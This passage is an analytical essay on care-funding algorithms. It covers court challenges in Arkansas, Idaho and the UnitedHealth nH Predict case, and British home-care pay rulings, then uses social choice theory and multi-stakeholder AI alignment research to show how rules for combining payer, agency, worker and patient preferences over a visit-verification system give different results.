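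The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this, arguing that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. That argument deserves more weight than the critics give it. Aged Care Insite says the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, so most overrides would probably raise it. Suppose a fixed budget pays for 100 people at $30,000 each, and assessors raise the funding of ten of them by $10,000 each. The extra $100,000 would have paid for about three people, who now have to wait and whom the assessors don't see.

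This is a reason to budget for overrides and to check who receives them, but it doesn't justify giving Ruth a level that everyone who has met her can see is wrong. If assessors keep overriding the algorithm in the same direction for people with dementia, that pattern is also evidence that its rules need to change, and the ban prevents the department from collecting it.

As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot override the result. A bill that the opposition senator Anne Ruston championed in June would restore that power, according to HelloCare (2026). In late November, a Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate legislation to restore it, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January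 2027 and to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

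## What courts have required of care algorithms and employers

People sometimes go to court when nobody inside a care programme can correct the software's output. Patients in Arkansas and Idaho have stopped their states from using formulas to cut care, and families are suing an American insurer over a tool that predicts how long patients need care. British home care workers have won pay for time between visits. American courts have been more willing to make payers explain a decision than to change payers' goals.

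A decision is *contestable* if the person it affects can get it reviewed and, if it is wrong, changed. That person needs notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a hearing where she can present evidence, and a reviewer who can change the result. Suppose Ruth's plan cuts her care from 14 hours a week to 10. A letter with the new number gives her notice, but to contest the cut she also needs to know that the nurse scored her as able to dress herself. She then needs a chance to show a hearing officer that she can't, and the officer must be able to restore her hours.

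Ruth's right to contest only lets her hold the plan to rules that already bind it. It does not make her the plan's principal, so she can't instruct the plan to fund evening visits, and she has no say in the next version of its table of minutes. The right can still limit a principal, because a payer that wants to spend less may have to keep her hours unchanged until it can justify cutting them.

### Arkansas and the missing public notice

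Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help a disabled patient received. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted patients into groups with set allowances of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood and other patients sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of the state supreme court's first ruling. The same cut would reduce Ruth's help from 14 hours a week to eight.

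The patients won without having to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. Arkansas law requires a department to notify the public before adopting a new rule. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rules properly (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The supreme court had already decided in 2017 that the patients did not need to go through the department's internal appeals first. This helped them considerably, because an internal appeal normally deals with one person's hours and they were challenging the rule that set everyone's.

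The department had an emergency rule in place by the end of the same week. Griffen blocked that rule too, because patients would probably have lost hours before anyone considered their comments, the newspaper reported in *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). Two days later he found the department in contempt of court, according to Davis in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The supreme court overturned the contempt finding. Kemp, a dissenting justice, thought the department had got round the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The programme served about 8,800 people at the time.

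The Arkansas Department of Human Services issued another rule while its appeal was pending. The circuit court found that the department had followed the correct procedure this time and lifted the injunction, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in April 2019, in an opinion by Justice Shawn Womack.

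The lawsuit gave patients time and a chance to comment, and comments sometimes change a rule. But it did not set a minimum number of hours of care, so a state could hear every objection, adopt a harsher formula and still meet the same notice requirement.

### Idaho and the unexplained budget

Patients in Idaho got further in court because they could challenge the formula itself. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in the state's waiver programme each had an annual budget that the cost of their care plan could not exceed. When the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare cut budgets in 2011, it called its reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the patients. The patients sued in January 2012.

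Judge Lynn Winmill described the tool in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited the patient, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software then added or subtracted dollars from a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one patient, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it adjusted for her other answers. The patient then received a letter with the total and copies of the forms, but no explanation of why the total had fallen since the year before.

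Idaho had built the tool from poor data. It started with 3,512 patient records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody or listed incomplete payments, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. (Winmill put the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the records discarded at the start.) Idaho argued that the remaining sample was statistically significant. The sample might have been good enough if the records had gone missing at random, but one region of the state was substantially underrepresented. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors were a sign of others that nobody had found.

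Idaho officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15% of patients, or 360 to 540 people. The state answered that the average patient spent less than her budget, but some patients could still run out of money before the end of the year. Idaho had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the tool each year, though it knew it should.

Idaho staff used to review disputed budgets, and 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up. This is not the tool's overall error rate, because people with good grounds for complaint are more likely to ask for a review. Idaho then abolished these reviews, so patients had to rely on formal appeals, which fell short on every part of contestability.

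| | What Idaho offered | What Winmill required |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that did not explain why the budget had fallen | A letter that explains what changed and how the assessor knows |
| Reasons | None for turning down an informal review, and no definition of the "health and safety" test that patients had to meet | Reasons for each refusal, and a written definition |
| Hearing | No use of the assessment booklet as evidence, and no guaranteed helper | Use of the relevant parts of the booklet, and a committed helper for each patient |
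| Power to change the result | A hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back | No order on this point |

As the last row shows, a patient could now go to her hearing with the booklet, a helper and a clear explanation, but the hearing officer would still have no power to raise her budget.

The requirement for a helper was probably the most useful to patients. In the programme, 859 people had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A hearing took two to four hours, after many more hours of gathering documents and finding witnesses. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure such a patient's appeal was filed if nobody volunteered, the programme manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

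### How the judge weighed the patients' claims

The patients relied on the constitutional right to due process, which stops a state from taking someone's property without a fair procedure. Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The federal appeals court held that the patients had a property interest in their benefits and upheld their injunction (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

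Courts decide how much procedure a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They consider how much she stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error and how much a better one would help, and what the better one would cost the government. Winmill applied this test to the assessment booklet. A few points could change a patient's budget by thousands of dollars, and assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets. The publisher feared that releasing the booklet would reduce sales and let people learn to answer the questions to their advantage. Winmill decided that a court order restricting who saw the booklet would address most of these concerns, so patients had to be able to use it.

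He also held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process in itself, and ordered Idaho to improve it and test it regularly. Under that holding, a state could lose over an unreliable formula even if it explained the formula fully and offered hearings.

But he would not rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons was unlawful. He wrote that the patients were in effect asking him to make Idaho ignore its budget, though the Supreme Court had said in *Olmstead* that a state's responsibility for community care is "not boundless". He also rejected their discrimination claim. Idaho could keep trying to limit its spending on each patient, as long as it did so accurately and gave its reasons.

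### Ten years without a new tool

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho agreed to replace the budget tool, aiming to do so within two years. It picked the Supports Intensity Scale after a working group that included the patients' lawyers compared three options. In 2021 the lawyers asked for the user's manual, which apparently nobody had asked about when the tool was chosen. Idaho was willing to share it, but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from patients even during an appeal "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, which had to look for another tool.

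Idaho also missed a court deadline of June 2022. In the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Winmill found the department in contempt, though he called it a close call. The department had postponed the new tool because of conditions attached to federal pandemic money, without asking him for more time. He ordered it to pay the patients' lawyers for one year of monitoring. The patients had also asked that, until the new tool was ready, the old one calculate budgets only for those who chose to have one. He refused, partly because this would delay the replacement. The department had also warned that the change could raise costs and lead to waiting lists. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements like this one.

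By then the judge had appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a court carry out its orders. In January 2026, the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

The delay has greatly benefited patients already in the programme. While the state works on a replacement, each keeps her highest budget since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) puts the assistance restored by the injunction at about $30 million a year, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 3,600 people. People who joined later have no earlier, higher budget to keep.

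Idaho can also save money by lowering the rates it pays for care, without cutting anyone's individual budget. In 2022 the legislature raised the rates for residential habilitation, which helps disabled people live independently, and part of the increase was for services linked to the settlement. Because the new tool never arrived, lawmakers proposed in 2026 to take that part back. House Bill 863 would cut the rates by $21.8 million in a year, according to News From The States. Together with earlier cuts, this would lower them by 10%, though the bill's supporters say they would still be 33% higher than four years before. Lower rates make a fixed budget go further only if agencies are still willing to work for them.

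### Lokken and the predicted length of stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a private payer and care after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the federal health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, so his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a blog post by a prominent critic of the insurance industry.

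The tool in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need. UnitedHealth has said that the tool serves as a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. Staff who missed this narrow target risked discipline, which made the prediction nearly a hard constraint.

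The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The 90% figure covers only denials that were appealed, though people often quote it as the tool's error rate. At those rates, out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 would have won, and the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than average.

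The second number is more damaging, if it is right. Suppose an insurer saves $5,000 on each of 1,000 denials, and two patients appeal and win. The insurer pays back $10,000 and keeps $4.99 million. So few appeals give it almost no financial reason to deny less often. Potter reports that patients across all Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. That appeal rate is 60 times the 0.2% alleged for nH Predict, so either people who need care after a hospital stay are much less likely to appeal, or the two figures count different things.

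The families mainly argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise. They say in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for a plan with a proper review of claims, and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for that review. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims go ahead but confirmed that they cover only breaches of the plan's own coverage terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). This is a narrow basis for controlling an algorithm, because an insurer that promised only a review "with the help of software" would be harder to sue for breach of contract.

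UnitedHealth still argues that Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the families should have finished the official appeals process before suing, and that they sued the wrong party, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025). The appeals argument failed in Arkansas. If it succeeds here, the families would have to show that they had used a process they say almost nobody uses.

So far the case has mostly produced information. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. The documents do not automatically become public, but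 the families' experts can use them.

The court has not yet decided whether the families may sue on behalf of everyone in their position. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question, and the court has since issued several more scheduling orders. In August, the families objected to a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no decision on the class and no judgment.

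### Pay between visits in Britain

British employers must pay home care workers at least the minimum wage over each pay period for all the hours that count as work, whatever the worker's contract says and however little the council pays the employer. Travel between patients generally counts as work, but travel from home to the first patient generally does not. The Employment Appeal Tribunal applied these principles to a home care worker in *Whittlestone v BJP Home Support* in 2013.

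Waiting is harder to classify, because a gap between visits may be free time or may be too short to use. In September 2020 a London employment tribunal ruled on claims by home care workers whose employers served patients for Haringey council. It counted travel between visits and waits of up to 60 minutes as working time. The decision does not bind other tribunals, which could set a different limit. For night shifts, the Supreme Court held in *Royal Mencap Society v Tomlinson-Blake* (2021) that a care worker who is allowed to sleep is entitled to the minimum wage only for the time when she is awake and working.

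The English worker who was out from seven until two and was paid for three and a quarter hours would have earned £24.21 at £7.45 an hour. At the early 2015 minimum wage of £6.50, that sum covered about 3.7 hours of work. If more than half an hour of her travel and waiting counted as work under these rules, and her other days were similar, her employer was breaking the law.

Hayes and Moore cite estimates that hundreds of thousands of home care workers in England earned less than the legal minimum, and argue that electronic monitoring contributes to this underpayment by separating paid time from working time. Clock-in records could also help a worker prove she was underpaid, since they show when each visit ended and the next began.

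The claim is against the employer, however. Hayes and Moore point out that government guidance did not require councils to ensure that their contractors' workers received the minimum wage. A council could keep paying only for the minutes that workers spend with patients, and an agency that lost in the tribunal would have to find the money for travel elsewhere or ask the council for a higher rate. This puts some pressure on the council, because no agency can lawfully supply care for less than the wages cost, but the pressure comes late and only if agencies refuse contracts at the old price.

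### How far courts change the payer's goal

None of the American rulings required a payer to buy a particular amount of care. Arkansas could use a formula once it had consulted the public, and Idaho could limit budgets once it had a reliable way to set them. This restraint is defensible because judges hear from the patients who sued but not from the people on the waiting list, and because legislators are supposed to decide how much to spend on care.

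Still, procedural requirements can protect patients from cuts, and some legal limits apply regardless of procedure. In Idaho, procedural requirements have kept about $30 million a year in patients' budgets, because the state could not cut those budgets until it had a fair way of doing so. Having to give reasons can also stop a cut that has no good justification. Even if the state explains its reasons clearly, a disabled person can challenge a cut that puts her at serious risk of ending up in an institution. Winmill left those claims open because the answer depended on each patient's circumstances. The British minimum wage is stricter still, since no amount of notice or consultation allows an employer to pay less.

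Procedural victories tend to be temporary. In Arkansas the protection ended once the state followed the proper rule-making procedure. They are also expensive. By March 2016 the Idaho patients' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay, and no patient on Medicaid could have paid that much up front. A class action solves the problem for a whole programme, but it needs a legal aid office or civil liberties group willing to spend years on it.

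None of these cases challenges electronic visit verification directly, and their reasoning would be hard to apply to it. The federal verification law gives nobody an express right to sue. When a payer refuses a bill, the agency goes unpaid but the patient's approved hours stay the same, so the payer could argue that the patient has lost nothing. Idaho made a similar argument about its budgets and failed. But Ruth would have to show that the refused bill delayed Denise's pay, that Denise left because of the delay, and that the care stopped as a result.

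A grievance system would be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. In 2024 CMS adopted a rule requiring states to run one for home care patients in fee-for-service, where the state pays agencies directly. CMS was due to start enforcing the rule on 9 July 2026. In a bulletin of 26 February 2026, it postponed enforcement until 31 December 2027, citing the burden on states, according to the trade publication OPEN MINDS.

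The delay doesn't directly affect Ruth, because federal rules already require managed care plans to have a grievance process. CMS also gave most states an extra year for visit verification, so the delay doesn't prove that it cares less about patients than about fraud. But states that were still late with verification after that year lost federal money, and they face no comparable penalty over the grievance system. Until the end of 2027, a fee-for-service patient whose worker is due at eight under her care plan but keeps arriving at eleven will have a grievance system to use only if her state has set one up early.

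## Combining several parties' goals into one objective

Courts can make a payer explain its rules, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be. A state that wanted its verification software to serve the payer, the agency, the worker and the patient would have to combine four sets of preferences into one decision, a step economists call *aggregation*. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) lists aggregation among the core problems remaining in aligning AI with people's preferences.

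### Four rules and three answers

Suppose the state can choose among three systems: constant tracking, which follows the worker's phone throughout the visit; attestation, in which the worker clocks in and out and the patient confirms the visit; and a signed timesheet. Each party scores each system out of 10. The scores here are invented.

| System | Payer | Agency | Worker | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
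| Constant tracking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Attestation | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Signed timesheet | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Write *u*ᵢ for the score that party *i* gives a system. Four common rules turn these scores into a choice:

- **Weighted sum.** Choose the system with the highest Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the party's weight.
- **Nash bargaining product**, named after the mathematician John Nash. Choose the system with the highest Π (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), where Π means multiplying the terms together. *d*ᵢ is the party's *fallback*, the score of what it gets if nobody agrees. A system that leaves any party below its fallback is out.
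- **Majority voting.** Compare the systems two at a time, with one vote per party, and choose the one that beats all the others.
- **Strict priority.** Choose the favourite system of the highest-ranked party, and use the next party's scores only to break ties.

With equal weights, fallbacks of zero and the payer ranked first, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Tracking | Attestation | Timesheet | Choice |
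|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 17 | 26 | 25 | Attestation |
| Nash product | 144 | 1,764 | 896 | Attestation |
| Majority (pairwise wins) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Timesheet |
| Payer first (payer's score) | 9 | 7 | 2 | Tracking |

Adding the four parties' scores puts attestation barely ahead of the timesheet. Multiplying them gives attestation almost twice the timesheet's score, because a product penalises any system that one party scores very low. Majority voting picks the timesheet, because three parties slightly prefer it and the payer's much stronger preference for attestation counts as only one vote.

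The result also depends on how much weight each party gets. If the payer counts *k* times as much as each other party, tracking scores 9*k* + 8, attestation 7*k* + 19 and the timesheet 2*k* + 23. The timesheet wins if *k* is below 0.8, and tracking wins only if *k* is above 5.5, which means the payer has more than about 65% of the total weight. So if a state accepts these scores and says it chose tracking by adding up everyone's interests, it must have given the payer at least that share.

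A state can protect the payer without ranking it first by requiring a payer score of at least 7 and then choosing the option that suits the other three parties best. This rules out the timesheet and leads to attestation. Federal law has a similar effect, because a state that relied on paper timesheets would lose some of its federal funding. Without the timesheet, attestation beats tracking by three votes to one, and strict priority for the payer is the only rule that still selects tracking.

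Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the payer ranks tracking first, then attestation, then the timesheet. The agency ranks attestation first, then the timesheet, then tracking, and the patient ranks the timesheet first, then tracking, then attestation. Tracking then beats attestation, attestation beats the timesheet, and the timesheet beats tracking, each by two votes to one. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences over three or more options satisfies five conditions that all seem plausible, including that there should be no dictator.

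Carichon and colleagues suggest looking for *Pareto-optimal* solutions, in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off, and then using clear measures to choose among them. All three systems in this example are Pareto-optimal, so the dispute is entirely about which measures to use.

### Why exaggeration pays

So far, everyone has reported their true scores. But the patient slightly prefers the timesheet to attestation, and under the equal-weight sum she can get it by lying. If she scores attestation at 5 instead of 7, its total falls to 24 and the timesheet wins with 25.

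The payer can respond by giving attestation 10 and the timesheet 0, which puts attestation ahead again by 27 to 23. If the agency, worker and patient then all give attestation 0 and the timesheet 10, the timesheet wins by 30 to 10. The scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, and adding them up gives the same result as a majority vote.

Lying about scores is riskier under the Nash product. A single zero makes the product zero, so every party has a veto. If the patient gives attestation a zero to get the timesheet, and the payer gives the timesheet a zero, tracking is the only system left. The patient gets tracking, which she rates at 2, when honesty would have given her attestation, which she rates at 7.

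Under strict priority, nobody has a reason to lie, because the payer gets its favourite option by telling the truth and the other parties' scores matter only in a tie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why this advantage is hard to get any other way. *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* states the theorem for a rule that takes a ranking of the options from each person and selects one option from a set of at least three. If such a rule is strategyproof and onto, it is dictatorial.

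*Strategyproof* means that nobody can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. *Onto* means that each option wins under at least one set of rankings. *Dictatorial* means that one particular person's first choice always wins.

The theorem is about rankings, whereas the example uses scores, but a broader result by Allan Gibbard covers both. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that any collective decision process without chance must have a dictator, allow only two outcomes, or be open to strategic voting.

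Both results allow for votes in which nobody gains by lying. The majority vote in this example is one, because the three parties who prefer the timesheet already have it and the payer cannot outvote them. The two-outcome exception applies if federal law leaves only tracking and attestation, and a simple majority vote between them then gives no party a reason to lie.

### Software that learns by watching

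Software could try to avoid dishonest answers by observing what people do. An *assistance game* models a robot that acts for a person while learning her goals from her behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to *N* people with different goals.

In the version they study most closely, each person first demonstrates what she wants. The robot infers a reward function *R*ᵢ for each person and chooses the course of action *τ* that maximises

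*W*(*R*₁(*τ*), …, *R*ₙ(*τ*))

with *n* people in all. *W* could be the sum of the rewards or the lowest of them, and Fickinger and colleagues use the sum. With one person, the robot and the person want the same thing, so she has every reason to teach it well. With several, the robot maximises the combined reward while each person wants to maximise her own.

Suppose the software sets a standard length for morning visits by averaging the visits it observes. Ruth wants 60 minutes and another patient wants 40, so the standard is 50. If Ruth drags her visits out to 80 minutes, the standard rises to the 60 she wants. She can calculate that length by multiplying the number of patients by her target and subtracting the other patient's visit length: 2 × 60 − 40 = 80. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the equivalent strategy against a widely used family of learning methods.

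Their remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the person giving them. They add a term for these consequences, so that each person maximises

*β* × (reward from her own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's action)

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M* and *β* is greater than *M*, each person does best by demonstrating honestly, whatever anyone else does. The simplest case is a single choice, where a misleading demonstration loses the person at least one point, counted *β* times, and the robot's action can gain them at most *M* points in return. For this guarantee to apply on a ten-point scale, Ruth would have to live with her own demonstration for more than ten days for each day under the software's choice.

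A demonstration's consequences help even when they are smaller. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a vote with three voters and three options, in which chance breaks ties. When the demonstration has no consequences, a voter's best choice depends on how the others vote for a third of her possible preferences. When the demonstration matters as much as the result, this falls to a ninth.

In home care, however, giving a misleading demonstration would burden some parties more than others. A worker who took a longer route to influence the software would lose her own time, but a payer could exaggerate its fear of fraud without giving anything up, because its officials do not have to clock in. Honest behaviour can also mislead. Some patients stay at home to avoid a location flag, and software trained on their movements might treat this as a preference for staying in.

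Demonstrations also tend to reveal only first choices. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which one person's rewards from three actions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Attestation is every party's second choice, so no party would demonstrate it either. If each party picked a system for itself, the software would record one choice of tracking and three of the timesheet.

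### From scores to claims

A score measures how much a party wants something, but not whether it has a good case for getting it. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) sees alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. It criticises two popular goals for AI as incomplete: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties. For example, telling verification software to be helpful doesn't settle whether it should help the payer or Ruth.

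Gabriel and Keeling also think that both answers rest on the wrong kind of justification, according to *A Matter of Principle*, the AI & Humanity Lab's summary of their joint paper. Because an AI system's conduct has to be justifiable to the people it affects, who may disagree about values, they propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. This develops an argument from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true morality.

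Thinking in terms of claims can change the results of the worked example. Suppose three of the agency's seven points for the timesheet come from how easy it makes overbilling, an advantage the agency could not justify to anyone else. Without those points, the timesheet's total falls from 25 to 22. The agency would then favour attestation by six points to four, so the majority for the timesheet becomes a two–two tie.

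Some claims are also stronger than others. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients want Denise at eight, and one has a claim three times as strong as the other's. Maximizing a weighted sum would send her to the patient with the stronger claim every morning. Proportional treatment would send her to the other patient one morning in four, perhaps by lottery.

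*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their own position, and so could not favour themselves, chose principles that put the worst-off first more often than those who knew their position. In the worked example, this means choosing the system with the highest minimum score, which is attestation, with a minimum of 6 against 2 for each of the others.

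But the timesheet's score of 2 comes from the payer, which is an institution. If only the other three parties count, the timesheet has the highest minimum score, 7. The payer's low score still deserves some weight because wasted money may keep people on a waiting list, but including those people directly would be more accurate.

### When the parties build the rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the parties involved in a food donation service build its decision rule. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Choosing the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods may receive less. Staff often chose organisations for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

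The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of the recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, poverty and how long ago they had last received food. A program used the answers to learn a model of each participant's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the learned model and five their own rule.

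For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings. With *m* options, each ranking gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*, and the option with the highest total wins. In the verification example, with one vote per party, the timesheet gets 6 points, attestation 4 and tracking 2.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The final algorithm used models from three staff members and eight representatives of recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times as many votes as each representative. If the payer had 46% of the votes on verification, the timesheet would still win with 108 points, against 100 for attestation and 92 for tracking. Attestation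 could not win outright under this rule, however the parties divided the votes, because everyone ranks it second.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index was 68 for the staff's decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

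Participation may not explain these gains. Staff tended to choose organisations they remembered, which were often those that had received food recently, and almost any program would have avoided that habit. Choosing recipients at random lowered the index to 32. Comparing the algorithm with one built by staff alone would have better tested whether involving everyone improved the decisions.

All the participants said that the charity's openness to several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. Seeing one another's models had mixed effects. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

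*People over algorithms*, from Food Rescue Hero, the platform that grew out of the charity, describes a tool that suggests recipients partly by how long they have gone without a donation. People make the decisions that depend on relationships. The tool was not yet in use when the paper came out.

*WeBuildAI* also argues that participants could hardly manipulate the algorithm, because each model affects many decisions that nobody can predict. But the Borda rule itself is easy to manipulate. Shah's lecture slides, *CSC304 L15*, quote Borda's reply to his critics that his scheme was "intended only for honest men", and give an example. Two voters rank four options b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. Option b wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b to the bottom of her list, a wins by 7 to 6.

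Unpredictable decisions make this kind of lie harder but don't rule out every kind. The representative of a small food pantry could overstate how much small organisations matter, which would help the pantry with every donation. Similarly, a payer that always prefers stricter checks could benefit from exaggerating their importance without knowing which visits are coming.

### Are the scores comparable?

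Adding the parties' scores assumes that a point is worth the same to each of them. If a point on the patient's scale is worth two on anyone else's, her scores should count double, which ties attestation and the timesheet at 33. If her scores count for more than double, the timesheet has the higher total.

Researchers often deal with this by putting everyone's scores on a common scale. In an earlier version of the work on assistance games, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's rewards add up to the same total. If the state divides each party's scores by that party's total, attestation wins by 1.53 to 1.49. But if it rescales each party's scores so that its least favourite system gets 0 and its favourite gets 10, which is just as reasonable, the timesheet wins by 30 to 28.8. Both methods look neutral, and the scores give no reason to prefer either one.

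The Nash product avoids part of this problem because doubling all of the patient's scores, including her fallback, doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Majority voting avoids it by ignoring how strongly each party feels. Money would provide a common unit, but Ruth can pay far less than a state to avoid the same inconvenience, so her preferences would count for less.

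### Does each party have one view?

The example gives all workers a single score for each system, but real workers disagree with one another and with their advocates. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* found both kinds of disagreement in a study of 11 workers and 15 advocates in New York State. The workers used a phone app that tracked their location and let them keep a journal, and the researchers asked both groups how such data might help.

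Workers mainly wanted immediate benefits for themselves, such as finding mistakes in their pay. The app helped with this in a few cases. One worker found that her overtime on a holiday was missing, and the researchers found that another's recorded and paid hours differed by about 30 minutes. Advocates were more interested in combining the data to organise workers and change policy. One advocate worried that workers who had reported a problem would feel they had done their part and not join a protest or strike.

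Advocates also expected workers to want to keep their data from employers, but some workers were willing to share it and worried more about their patients' privacy. One turned off location tracking because it might reveal a patient's address. Workers disagreed among themselves too. One hoped her employer would see how much she did each day, while another feared that reporting extra tasks could get someone fired.

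Even the advocates had different priorities. Those from a group that organises workers cared most about worker protections, while those from a coalition that includes disabled people and family caregivers cared more about how workers are distributed and what care patients need. The sample probably understates the disagreement, because most of the workers came through the first group, and one of its organisers described these workers as more committed to activism than others.

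Such differences can change the result. Suppose the worker's scores in the example are averages for three people, who give attestation 8, 8 and 2 and the timesheet 7, 7 and 10. The averages are still 6 and 8, but two of the three workers prefer attestation. If the workers' representative votes with the majority of workers, the parties split two to two between attestation and the timesheet. If she votes according to the average, the timesheet wins three to one.

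### Who is at the table?

The people who eat the donated food did not help build the algorithm in Pittsburgh. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally do not know how the service works and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Home care has the same difficulty. Ruth may be unable to answer 50 questions about verification, and an agency that spoke for her would also be considering its own bills.

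The four-party example leaves out Ruth's daughter and people on the waiting list. If the daughter and one person on the waiting list both prefer attestation to the timesheet, adding them turns the timesheet's three-to-one majority into a three-to-three tie. A designer who picks the participants can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's score or the voting rule.

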